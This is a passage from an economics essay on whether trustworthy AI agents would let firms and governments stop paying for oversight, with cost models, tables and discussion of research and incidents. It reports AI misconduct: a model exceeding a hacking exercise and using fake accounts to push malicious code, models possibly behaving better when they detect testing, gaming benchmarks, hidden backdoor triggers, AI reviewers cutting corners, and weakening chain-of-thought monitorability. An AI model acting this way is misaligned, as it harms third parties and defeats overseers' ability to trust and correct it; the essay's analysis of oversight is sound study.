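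Pinter considers instead a charge on AI capacity that is returned to households and does not depend on tracing harm to a particular firm. In his example with two industries, an equal charge on both, set at 10% of the average cost of installing one more unit of capacity, benefits people as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption. Charging only the first industry also helps, but charging only the second does harm, because more AI capacity in the second makes the first industry's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the first industry's agents back into useful work. A government would have to know which industry was which before it could safely charge them different rates.

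## What trustworthy models would save

Liability and insurance change how much firms spend on checking agents. If firms could trust the agents, they might need to spend very little. The argument that this would make an economy much more productive has four premises:

1. Firms and governments spend a lot on oversight.
2. They spend it because they do not trust the people or machines doing the work.
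3. Someone could establish cheaply that an AI model is trustworthy.
4. The people and computers freed from oversight would produce something useful.

### The largest possible gain

Suppose oversight takes a share *g* of an economy's resources and the rest produces all of its output. If oversight became unnecessary and the freed resources were as productive as the others, output would rise by

gain = *g* / (1 − *g*)

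If 20 workers in every 100 guard the other 80, freeing all 20 to produce raises the number of producers from 80 to 100, a gain of 25%. The largest possible gain always equals the overhead, which is the number of guards divided by the number of producers. OpenAI's overhead is 20%, so without monitoring it could run at most 20% more of the work it now monitors on the same chips.

Some of supervisors' work would have to continue. If half of the guards' work is useful coordination, such as scheduling shifts, only ten of the 20 guards can move to production, and output rises by 10/80, or 12.5%.

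### How much agents cost the economy

The 25% comes from guard labor, which mostly watches people, and better AI models do not make people more trustworthy. Removing only AI oversight would save much less. For example, if agents' work accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and checking adds 20% to the cost of that work, removing the checks would save about 1% of total costs.

That saving would grow as agents did more of the work. If agents made up 30% of the economy's costs, the same overhead would come to 6% of the economy's costs. But most of the benefit of using agents may come from their low price, which firms can benefit from without trusting them. In the earlier insurance example, switching to monitored agents saved the firm $33,910 a day. Trusting them completely would save another $1,890, about 5% of the combined saving.

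### What "trustworthy" would have to mean

A model with better aims could still make mistakes or follow a stranger's instructions. Only about a tenth of the time people spend reviewing AI-written code seems to go beyond what human-written code would need. If oversight takes a fifth of all resources and better aims remove only a tenth of that oversight, output rises by 2.5%.

People who expect large savings can reply that a trustworthy agent needs more than good aims. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that people will want agents that shop, negotiate and apply for jobs on their behalf to be capable, to know their preferences and to act on them faithfully. An agent with these qualities that also ignored strangers' instructions would need very little checking.

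Under this broader meaning, distrust explains much more of the cost of oversight. But a developer has to establish much more about a model, since testing whether it is honest provides little evidence about whether it will misread an invoice. Some checking would also remain because people cannot fully say what they want. Shahidi and colleagues expect better models to misunderstand their users less often, but they think errors caused by users' own vagueness may persist.

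### The cost of establishing trust

Establishing trust should be cheaper for a machine than for a workforce, because a developer who verifies a model learns something about every copy of it, while an employer who interviews a job candidate learns about only one person. If verification costs $100 million and the copies do $5 billion of work before a newer model replaces them, verification adds 2% to the cost of the work, compared with a 20% overhead for monitoring. A developer that could stop monitoring after verification would break even once the copies had done $500 million of work.

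It is unclear whether anyone can verify a model that well. In a 2024 interview about government and society on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, said a model could behave normally almost all the time and change its loyalties when it received a particular code word. He compared this to Windows, which Russia or China could buy and inspect without any hope of finding every flaw.

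Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a trigger. Even a tester who knew it was a six-digit number would need about 500,000 attempts on average, and a real trigger could be any phrase. Access to the training data would help, but Shulman did not think it would be enough, because people have hidden flaws in open-source programs whose code anyone can read. A developer with a lead over its rivals might also refuse to hand over the model.

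He was more hopeful about the long run. Once the methods are in textbooks, governments and firms could train their own advisers. Until then, a weaker model that someone trusts could cross-examine a stronger one, since following an argument is often easier than finding it. Political factions could each send auditors whom their own side believes. These measures are also oversight, so they save only the difference between their cost and that of the monitoring they replace.

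The standard of proof also depends on the stakes. Shulman was mostly concerned with armies and governments, where one hidden trigger could be disastrous. A firm that uses an agent to sort customer emails can reasonably rely on a good track record. Verification is therefore likely to become cheap first in low-stakes work, where firms have little reason to spend much on checking anyway. This makes the premise that verification will be cheap the weakest of the four, at least for the work where oversight costs most.

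### What the freed resources would do

Computing power is easy to reuse, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed, but people take longer to move to new jobs, and they need equipment. Economists often assume that, with a fixed stock of machines and buildings, output is proportional to labor raised to the power of two thirds. On that assumption, the 25% increase in producers would raise output by about 16% at first, and the 12.5% increase would raise it by about 8%.

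A more serious difficulty is that people may use the freed resources to compete with one another. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI has made job applications so cheap that many employers now receive several times as many as before. Suppose an application used to cost the applicant $20 to prepare and the employer $5 to read. If AI cuts the applicant's cost to $1 and people send ten times as many applications, every $25 previously spent on applications becomes $60, while the number of jobs stays the same.

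The agents in this example may be perfectly loyal to their users, and so may two agents that haggle over rent. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents starting to negotiate a summer 2027 rental in January 2026, because an agent's time costs so little. A longer negotiation may change who gets the money, but it doesn't produce another apartment.

Websites and employers will try to protect themselves. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for visits, and Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to charge for posts or ask users to prove that they are human. Paying for these defenses is a guarding cost that trustworthy agents would create.

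Still, most work is not a contest of this kind. Agents can also reduce what economists call transaction costs, the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its word. They can help people find jobs or products that suit them better. Congestion will probably keep the gain below the full 12.5% or 25%, but it gives little reason to expect no gain at all.

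### Work that nobody delegates

The calculations so far include only what firms now spend on oversight. They leave out tasks that firms don't give to agents because checking the work would cost too much. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a firm, an agent can do it for $2, and a review would cost $12. The firm would lose $4 by delegating the task, so it doesn't, and its accounts show no oversight cost. If the review became unnecessary, the firm would gain $8 by delegating the task.

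The $8 gain is for a task that nobody does today. If an employee does it by hand for $9, the firm already earns $1 and would gain only $7 by switching to the agent.

This hidden gain can be larger than the visible saving. For example, a firm might have 1,000 possible tasks, with values spread evenly between $0 and $20. An agent can do any of them for $2, and nobody does them by hand. The table shows what the firm would gain if it no longer had to check the agent's work.

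| Cost of one check | Tasks delegated today | Saved on checks | Gained from new tasks | New tasks' share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 850 | $850 | $25 | 3% |
| $6 | 600 | $3,600 | $900 | 20% |
| $12 | 300 | $3,600 | $3,600 | 50% |
| $18 | 0 | $0 | $8,100 | 100% |

The firm spends the same amount on oversight whether a check costs $6 or $12, but the hidden gain from trust, beyond the oversight spending saved, is four times as large at $12. At $18 the firm spends nothing on oversight, yet it would gain the most from trust. Oversight spending is therefore a poor guide to what trustworthy agents would be worth, especially in work that is hard to check.

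Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of gain to matter more than replacing today's human intermediaries. They argue that agents will take on many tasks that people "would not have attempted at all". An agent could diagnose a broken sink, find the parts, choose a plumber and book the visit. It could also write a small program for a single user and keep trying after repeated failures. Their argument is mostly about low cost, but the user also has to trust the agent, because spending an hour checking its choice of plumber would cancel much of the benefit.

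Advice is another kind of work that people might not delegate because they cannot check it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that a government deciding how to regulate an AI company could hardly rely on that company's own model. He said that if different parties could trust an AI's honesty, that could be a "linchpin" for better policy.

His main example was COVID-19, which he estimated did more than $10 trillion of damage. He argued that trusted AI advisers could have helped governments detect the outbreak sooner, test vaccines faster and order more of them. Officials, who often avoid bold decisions for fear of blame, could have pointed to advice that everyone knew to be honest. If such advice had prevented even 1% of the damage, it would have been worth more than $100 billion, but nobody knows how much it would have prevented.

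Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge, and that many people would distrust even an adviser with an excellent record. Shulman replied that leaders want results that make them popular, and that even 5% of voters could swing elections if they took such advice seriously. His reply is fairly convincing for a pandemic, which nearly everyone wants to end, but less so where a leader benefits from a policy that harms the public, because honest advice would only tell him how to carry it out.

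### What trust does among people

Human societies offer some evidence of what trust is worth. Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, found in surveys from 29 market economies that countries with more trust and stronger civic norms performed better economically. They also found more trust in countries with higher and more equal incomes and better-educated people, so prosperity may produce trust as well as result from it.

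Forrester and Nowrasteh (2023) criticize the whole literature on trust and economic output for weak survey data and too little theory, and note that experiments give radically different results. Comparisons between countries therefore give no reliable figure for how much an increase in trust would raise output.

Evidence from inside firms is more useful here because it concerns delegation directly. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), surveyed almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 12 countries. They asked how much plant managers could hire, invest, introduce products and make marketing decisions without headquarters. They compared the answers with the percentage of people in the headquarters' region who said most people can be trusted.

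In their model, a chief executive delegates some of each plant's problems and solves the rest herself. Her time limits the number of plants she can run:

*n* = 1 / ((1 − *F*) × *h*)

Here *F* is the fraction of problems she delegates, and *h* is the fraction of her time it would take to solve all of one plant's problems. If *h* is a tenth, she can run 20 plants by delegating half of the problems, or 50 by delegating four fifths.

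Delegation also leads to more errors. If plant managers mishandle one problem in ten, each plant's output falls from 95% of its potential to 92% when she delegates more. But total output, before wages and training, rises from the equivalent of 19 plants at full potential to 46. A person who reviews agents' work also has limited attention, and could oversee many more agents if each needed less of it.

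The survey results fit the model, though the effect is modest. Bloom and colleagues found that regions with 12 percentage points more trust had 0.15 standard deviations more delegation. After they adjusted for country, industry, firm size, workers' skills and other factors, the difference fell to 0.07. Moving from the least trusting region in the data (Assam in India, at 13%) to the most trusting (Norrland in Sweden, at 76%) would raise delegation by 0.37 standard deviations.

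Bloom and colleagues also found some evidence that trust causes delegation. Multinational firms gave more freedom to plants in countries that people in the firm's home country trusted. A French firm's plant in Belgium, for example, typically had more freedom than one in Britain. General differences between countries can't easily explain this pattern, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for both the home country and the plant's location.

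Trust seemed to matter more when the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant, which makes monitoring harder. The estimated effect was more than three times as large as when the chief executive worked at the same site. But both estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance.

The correlation between trust and guard labor across countries is only −0.14, so trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in guard labor. If trust mainly saved on guards, trusting countries should have far fewer of them. The number of countries is small, though, so the true relationship may be stronger.

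Results from inside firms suggest why the correlation might be so weak. Bloom and colleagues found that trusting regions had larger firms, and a larger firm needs more supervisors even if each worker needs less watching. Trust would then lead people to delegate more work without greatly reducing the number of guards. If AI agents follow the same pattern, most of the benefit of trustworthy models will come from work that firms do not delegate today, and the savings on oversight may be much smaller.

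The comparison is limited because the surveys measure what people believe about strangers, and those beliefs can be wrong. A firm that trusted an unreliable agent would delegate more to it and then lose money.

### Could agents replace human guards?

Trustworthy agents could also replace human guard labor. In the companion interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman described a robot nanny that would never harm a child or get lazy when the parents were out of sight. Employers would like the same reliability in a supervisor or a night watchman. If agents did all the guarding now done by 20 of every 100 workers, at a tenth of the cost, they would free resources worth 18 workers. Output could then rise by up to 22.5%, compared with 1% from dropping checks on the agents themselves.

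Cheaper monitoring might not lead employers to spend less on it, however. In the labor discipline example, the employer spends the same amount on monitoring however cheap it becomes. She would get more work out of her staff, but they would have to work harder, so the rise in output would overstate the combined benefit to her and her staff.

A guard that one party can trust may be dangerous to others. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that democracies depend partly on soldiers who would refuse to join a coup. If machines replaced those soldiers and obeyed every order, a president or general could seize power without persuading anyone. He therefore wants automated police and soldiers to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them.

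Somebody also has to decide which orders are illegal. In several Latin American crises, the president and congress each claimed to be in the right, and the army chose between them. Shulman suggests that rival parties should jointly audit the machines and agree by a large majority on the principles the machines follow. Joint audits make verification more expensive. If four parties each insisted on their own $100 million audit of a model that does $5 billion of work, verification would add 8% to the cost of that work instead of 2%.

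People may also want more guarding as they grow richer. In the 80,000 Hours interview on economics, Wiblin called safety "something of a luxury good" and suggested that a rapidly growing society might give up some income for more safety. Shulman agreed that people might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month. But he thought countries would find it hard to slow down together, because each would fear falling behind the others, especially militarily.

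Countries keep armies mainly because they distrust one another, and trusting their own AI models would not change that. To spend less on armies, governments would have to agree on limits and be able to check that the others kept to them. Shulman thinks AI could help rivals reach such agreements, but only if both sides could trust the same model or check its claims with models of their own.

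## Why checking might continue with trustworthy models

Firms have more choice about checking than governments with rival armies do, because they can drop any check that costs more than it saves. Better models would make many checks a waste of money, but others would remain worthwhile, and a firm may have trouble telling them apart.

### When a check pays

A check is worth its price if

chance of harm × chance that the check catches it × loss > cost of the check

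Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, each harmful run would cost the firm $1 million, and a check catches 80% of them in time. Checking a run is then worth 0.0001 × 0.8 × $1,000,000, or $80. If a better model causes harm in one run in a million, the check is worth $0.80, and a firm that pays $1 for it loses money.

But a firm that trusts its agent more may also give it more power. An agent that used to pay a few suppliers might take over the whole company's payments, so one bad run could cost $100 million. The check is then worth $80 again, even though the agent is a hundred times as reliable as before.

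| Loss from a bad run | Value of a check if harm occurs in 1 run in 10,000 | Value if harm occurs in 1 run in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.80 | less than $0.01 |
| $1 million | $80 | $0.80 |
| $100 million | $8,000 | $80 |

The stakes will not rise for every agent. One that summarizes meetings can do only limited damage, however much its owner trusts it. A firm can also cap its losses, for instance by having its bank reject any payment above $50,000. Where the stakes do rise, the work is often worth more too. An $80 check costs 80 times as much as a $1 run, but it adds less than 1% to the cost of a $10,000 job. Firms can therefore keep checking even as the cost of checks falls to almost nothing as a share of the total.

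### What it costs to show that a check is unnecessary

To use the rule, a firm has to know how often its agent causes harm, and rare harm is expensive to measure. With a $1 check, an 80% catch rate and a $1 million loss, the check costs more than it saves on average once harm occurs in fewer than one run in 800,000. At that rate, the check would catch harm about once in a million runs. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the firm would have to check about 3 million runs and find no harm, which would cost $3 million.

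The same reasoning works for any check. If it costs *c* and the loss is *L*, the check breaks even when it catches something in *c* / *L* of runs. The firm needs about three times *L* / *c* clean runs to rule out that rate, and pays *c* for each:

cost of proof = 3 × (*L* / *c*) × *c* = 3 × *L*

Showing by experience alone that a check is unnecessary costs about three times the loss it guards against, however much each check costs. If a bad run could cost $100 million, that comes to $300 million. A firm that would settle for 63% confidence could spend a third as much. The checks would also prevent some harm if the agent turned out to be worse than the firm hoped.

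Firms that use the same agent can share the expense. If a hundred firms each run it a million times a month, together they reach 3 million runs in less than a day, and each pays $30,000. This works only if the agent behaves about the same for all of them. Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and Gardhouse and colleagues report that results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

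### What tests of trust have found

Counting clean runs also fails if an agent behaves better when it detects a test. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

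Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models realizing they were being evaluated. Firms can check less if training explains it, but if the models behaved better because they knew about the evaluation, the bad behavior could return as soon as an agent detects that nobody is looking.

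Anthropic's research gives mixed evidence about whether good behavior carries over from one setting to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents describing how Anthropic wants Claude to act also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. A customer who saw only the test scores could not have told which training had improved behavior more broadly.

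Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If so, a model's good record in customer service is weak evidence about how it would handle payroll, and a firm has to test the two uses separately. Cotra (2026) also complains, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

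Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It gives two reasons: severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Because the argument relies partly on monitoring, it cannot show that Anthropic could do without monitoring. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

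In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers guessed that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything.

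Trust based on a model's limited abilities no longer applies when a stronger model replaces it, so that trust offers little reassurance to anyone who hopes to stop checking.

Monitoring could supply better evidence, but one of its main sources, the model's written reasoning, is getting worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do. Either ability could make the written reasoning less informative. Models that predict text better in their initial training also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.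 UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Firms won't necessarily spend more on monitoring when it becomes harder. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, a check that was worth $80 is worth $40, and a firm that pays $50 for it should stop. The firm might switch to other checks, such as examining the agent's actions, or accept more risk. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's own alignment as the main protection against misalignment in large-scale use by customers and states that "there is no substitute for this."

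### Testing every new model

Even a successful test covers only the models tested. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments repeatedly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in March METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

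Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something that needs continual maintenance. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight keeps agents aligned only while the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, alignment decays unless people get better tools or training for oversight. They have not measured how fast it would decay.

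Frequent replacement also raises the cost of verifying that models are trustworthy, relative to the work they do. If a model does $1 billion of work before it is replaced instead of $5 billion, a $100 million verification adds 10% to the cost of the work instead of 2%. An added 10% is half of OpenAI's overhead for monitoring.

However, developers may not need to assess each new model from scratch. Anthropic argued in 2025 that its assessment of Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This is reasonable for small updates, since a successor trained in nearly the same way probably inherits much of its predecessor's character. The argument is weaker for large updates, and Anthropic notes in the limitations of its August report that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

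Another way to save money is to assess the company instead of each model. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by examining the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes periodic assessments of this kind as more promising than a separate one for each release. A developer that releases six models a year would then need perhaps two assessments instead of six, but a model released just after an assessment could be in use for months before the next one.

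### Honest mistakes

An agent with good aims can still misread an invoice. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that a model that works 99% of the time may still need someone to check all of its output, because nobody knows in advance which 1% is wrong.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, ten of them contain a serious mistake, and each report costs $10 to check. Checking them all costs $10,000. If the checks catch 80% of the mistakes, they find eight, at $1,250 each. A law firm might well pay that, because a court can throw out a brief over one invented citation. A firm that uses the reports for rough internal planning probably would not. If only one report in 1,000 contained a serious mistake, the average cost per mistake found would be $12,500, and even the law firm might hesitate.

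An agent that honestly reports its doubts can make its mistakes cheaper to find. Suppose it marks 50 of the reports as doubtful, and those 50 contain eight of the ten mistakes. Checking only the marked reports costs $500 and finds six or seven mistakes, at about $78 each. The firm spends $9,500 less than if it checked every report, but misses three or four mistakes instead of two. If an agent marked its doubtful reports this accurately, the firm would stop most routine checking long before the agent stopped making mistakes.

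Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that reliability is improving quickly. According to Tawil, they found that nearly two years of rapid progress in what models can do brought "only modest reliability gains". Their comparison ends with models from late 2025, so it doesn't cover current ones.

### Attackers who respond to checks

Attacks might become more common if a firm stops checking for them, whereas honest mistakes do not. Suppose it costs an attacker $5 to plant a malicious instruction where an agent will read it. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $10,000, so an attempt earns $10 on average, which is more than it costs. If the firm adds a check that stops 80% of the successful attacks, an attempt earns only $2, which is less than the $5 it costs, and attackers look for other targets.

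The prospect of getting caught can deter people from trying to misdirect an agent, even if the agent has nothing to lose and isn't deterred itself. A firm whose check deters these attacks sees none and may decide that the check is useless. If it drops the check, attacks become profitable again. A firm that applies the rule to attacks should therefore use the chance of harm it would face without the check, which it can't observe while the check is running.

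A sufficiently resistant model would not need checking. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the average attempt would earn $1, and attackers would give up. Models were not that resistant in early 2026, when such attacks still succeeded at "relatively high" rates despite improvements, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report by Machine Herald (2026). Narrow permissions also help, because they reduce what a successful attack can earn.

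### Checks required by law

Some firms would have to keep people overseeing AI even if this always cost more than it saved. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For certain systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

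Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed these duties along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems. They start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as education and the administration of justice, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 applies to a system because of its purpose, so a good record does not exempt it. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a day for $1 each, and pays one person $400 a day to oversee it. The overhead is 40%, and a more trustworthy model would not by itself lower it. But if the same person can oversee 10,000 applications a day, the overhead falls to 4%. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy but doesn't set a general number of overseers, so the bank could probably have each person cover more applications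 as the system proved reliable.

The law is therefore a reason to expect some permanent oversight, though not much. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk systems under the Act, which means many firms will use agents without any duty under Article 14. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people. Legislators can change such rules, and they have already postponed these.

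### Cheaper checks and more of them

When monitoring gets cheaper, firms can end up doing more of it, as trucking companies did when recorders became available. The effect on spending depends on how many checks become worthwhile at the lower price. Suppose a firm's agents do 10,000 runs a day. By the rule for when a check pays, checking is worth $50 on 100 of them, $5 on 900 and $0.50 on the other 9,000.

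| Price of a check | Runs worth checking | Daily spending | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $9,500 |
| $0.10 | 10,000 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| $0.01 | 10,000 | $100 | $14,000 |

The firm spends the same after each of the first two price cuts because it buys ten times as many checks each time, which gives it more protection for the same money. By the third cut it already checks everything, so its spending falls. I chose the numbers to keep spending level in the first three rows. With other numbers, spending could rise or fall.

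If trustworthy agents made harm a hundred times rarer, each check would be worth a hundredth as much. At $0.10 a check, the firm would then check only the 100 riskiest runs and spend $10 a day instead of $1,000. Cheaper monitoring can offset that drop in spending only if the stakes rise or firms find new things to look for.

Cheap checks can cover a very large number of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems during hacking tests. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

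One person reading the flagged transcripts at a minute each would have needed about 77 working years, so the wider search would hardly have been possible without AI. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. The low price made it feasible, but the fourth incident prompted it. A company whose agents had never caused trouble would have had less reason to look.

### Overseeing AI as an occupation

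Some writers expect checking to become a main form of human work. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human jobs, and suggest that telling AI what to do might count as part of control. The economics writer Noah Smith goes further on his blog, Noahpinion, where he says he thinks people's main productive function in ten or twenty years will be to keep AI systems working on what people want.

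Smith expects middle managers' pay to rise relative to that of the people they supervise. AI has made reports, code and research papers easy to produce, but someone still has to check whether they are any good. He praises Bill Lumbergh, the tiresome boss in the film *Office Space*, who pesters his engineers for paperwork. Lumbergh knows less than the engineers do, but he keeps them working toward the company's goals.

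Smith gives several reasons why AI won't take over checking too. An AI reviewer may have biases of its own. He cites an experiment in which Xu and colleagues found that models screening résumés preferred those that the same model had written, even when the quality was equal. The researchers could reduce this bias by about half, but only after deciding that they didn't want it. Smith also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who found that AI reviewers often cheat and cut corners like the agents they review. A third model added to check the second might have the same problem. And society can punish a scientist who signs a fraudulent paper, which gives her a reason to check it.

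Smith is probably right that people will always have to decide what they want, but this is a different job from checking and may take much less time. A homeowner has to tell an architect how many bedrooms she wants, but if she trusts him, she does not inspect his calculations. Smith treats verification and alignment as nearly the same thing because both compare the result with somebody's wishes. The time they take can differ a lot, though, since finding a hidden error may take all day even if stating the wish took only a minute.

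The number of reviewers also depends on whether agents' work grows faster than the need for review falls. If a firm's agents do ten times as much work and the share that people review falls to a tenth of what it was, the firm needs as many reviewers as before. If the work only triples and the share falls by the same amount, it needs 30% as many.

Even if overseeing AI becomes the "main occupation" of the remaining workers, very few people may be doing it in the long run. Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four automatic checkouts and one employee to watch them. All the human work at the checkouts is now oversight, when none of it was before, but three people have lost their jobs. Tawil does expect AI to create new jobs in evaluation, monitoring and quality assurance, at least in the short term.

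### What happened to elevator attendants

People have stopped watching many machines that once needed an attendant. Tawil mentions elevator operators among the jobs that technology gradually eliminated. Many people who expect trustworthy AI to end most checking have in mind a story where passengers learn that the machine is safe and the attendant leaves.

Push-button elevators that passengers could operate themselves existed by the early twentieth century, but many large buildings kept their attendants until the 1950s or later. Passengers' distrust was only one obstacle to removing attendants. Older elevators needed someone to stop the car level with the floor and open the doors, and tall buildings needed a way to coordinate several cars. Better controls gradually automated this work. Attendants' wages and strikes, such as the one that disrupted New York's office buildings in 1945, gave landlords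 reasons to install them.

Most of an elevator attendant's job was operating the elevator, and only part of it was guarding the passengers. Their disappearance is better evidence that machines can replace operators than that people stop checking machines once they trust them. Buildings still pay for maintenance, alarm buttons and regular safety inspections, but an inspector who comes once or twice a year costs far less than an attendant who rides in the car all day. If oversight of AI changed in the same way, it would continue indefinitely at an expense hardly anyone would notice.

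Elevators are also much easier to trust than AI agents. An elevator travels up and down one shaft, can harm only the people in or near it, and cannot be redirected by instructions in a stranger's email. Its design may stay the same for decades, so a long safety record is evidence that it will remain safe.

If an agent only matches invoices to orders, reads nothing from outside the firm and cannot send money, the firm could check its work every day for a year and then switch to an annual inspection, much like an elevator's. But developers replace models much more often than landlords replace elevators, so the firm might have to restart the daily checks with a new model before the year was over.
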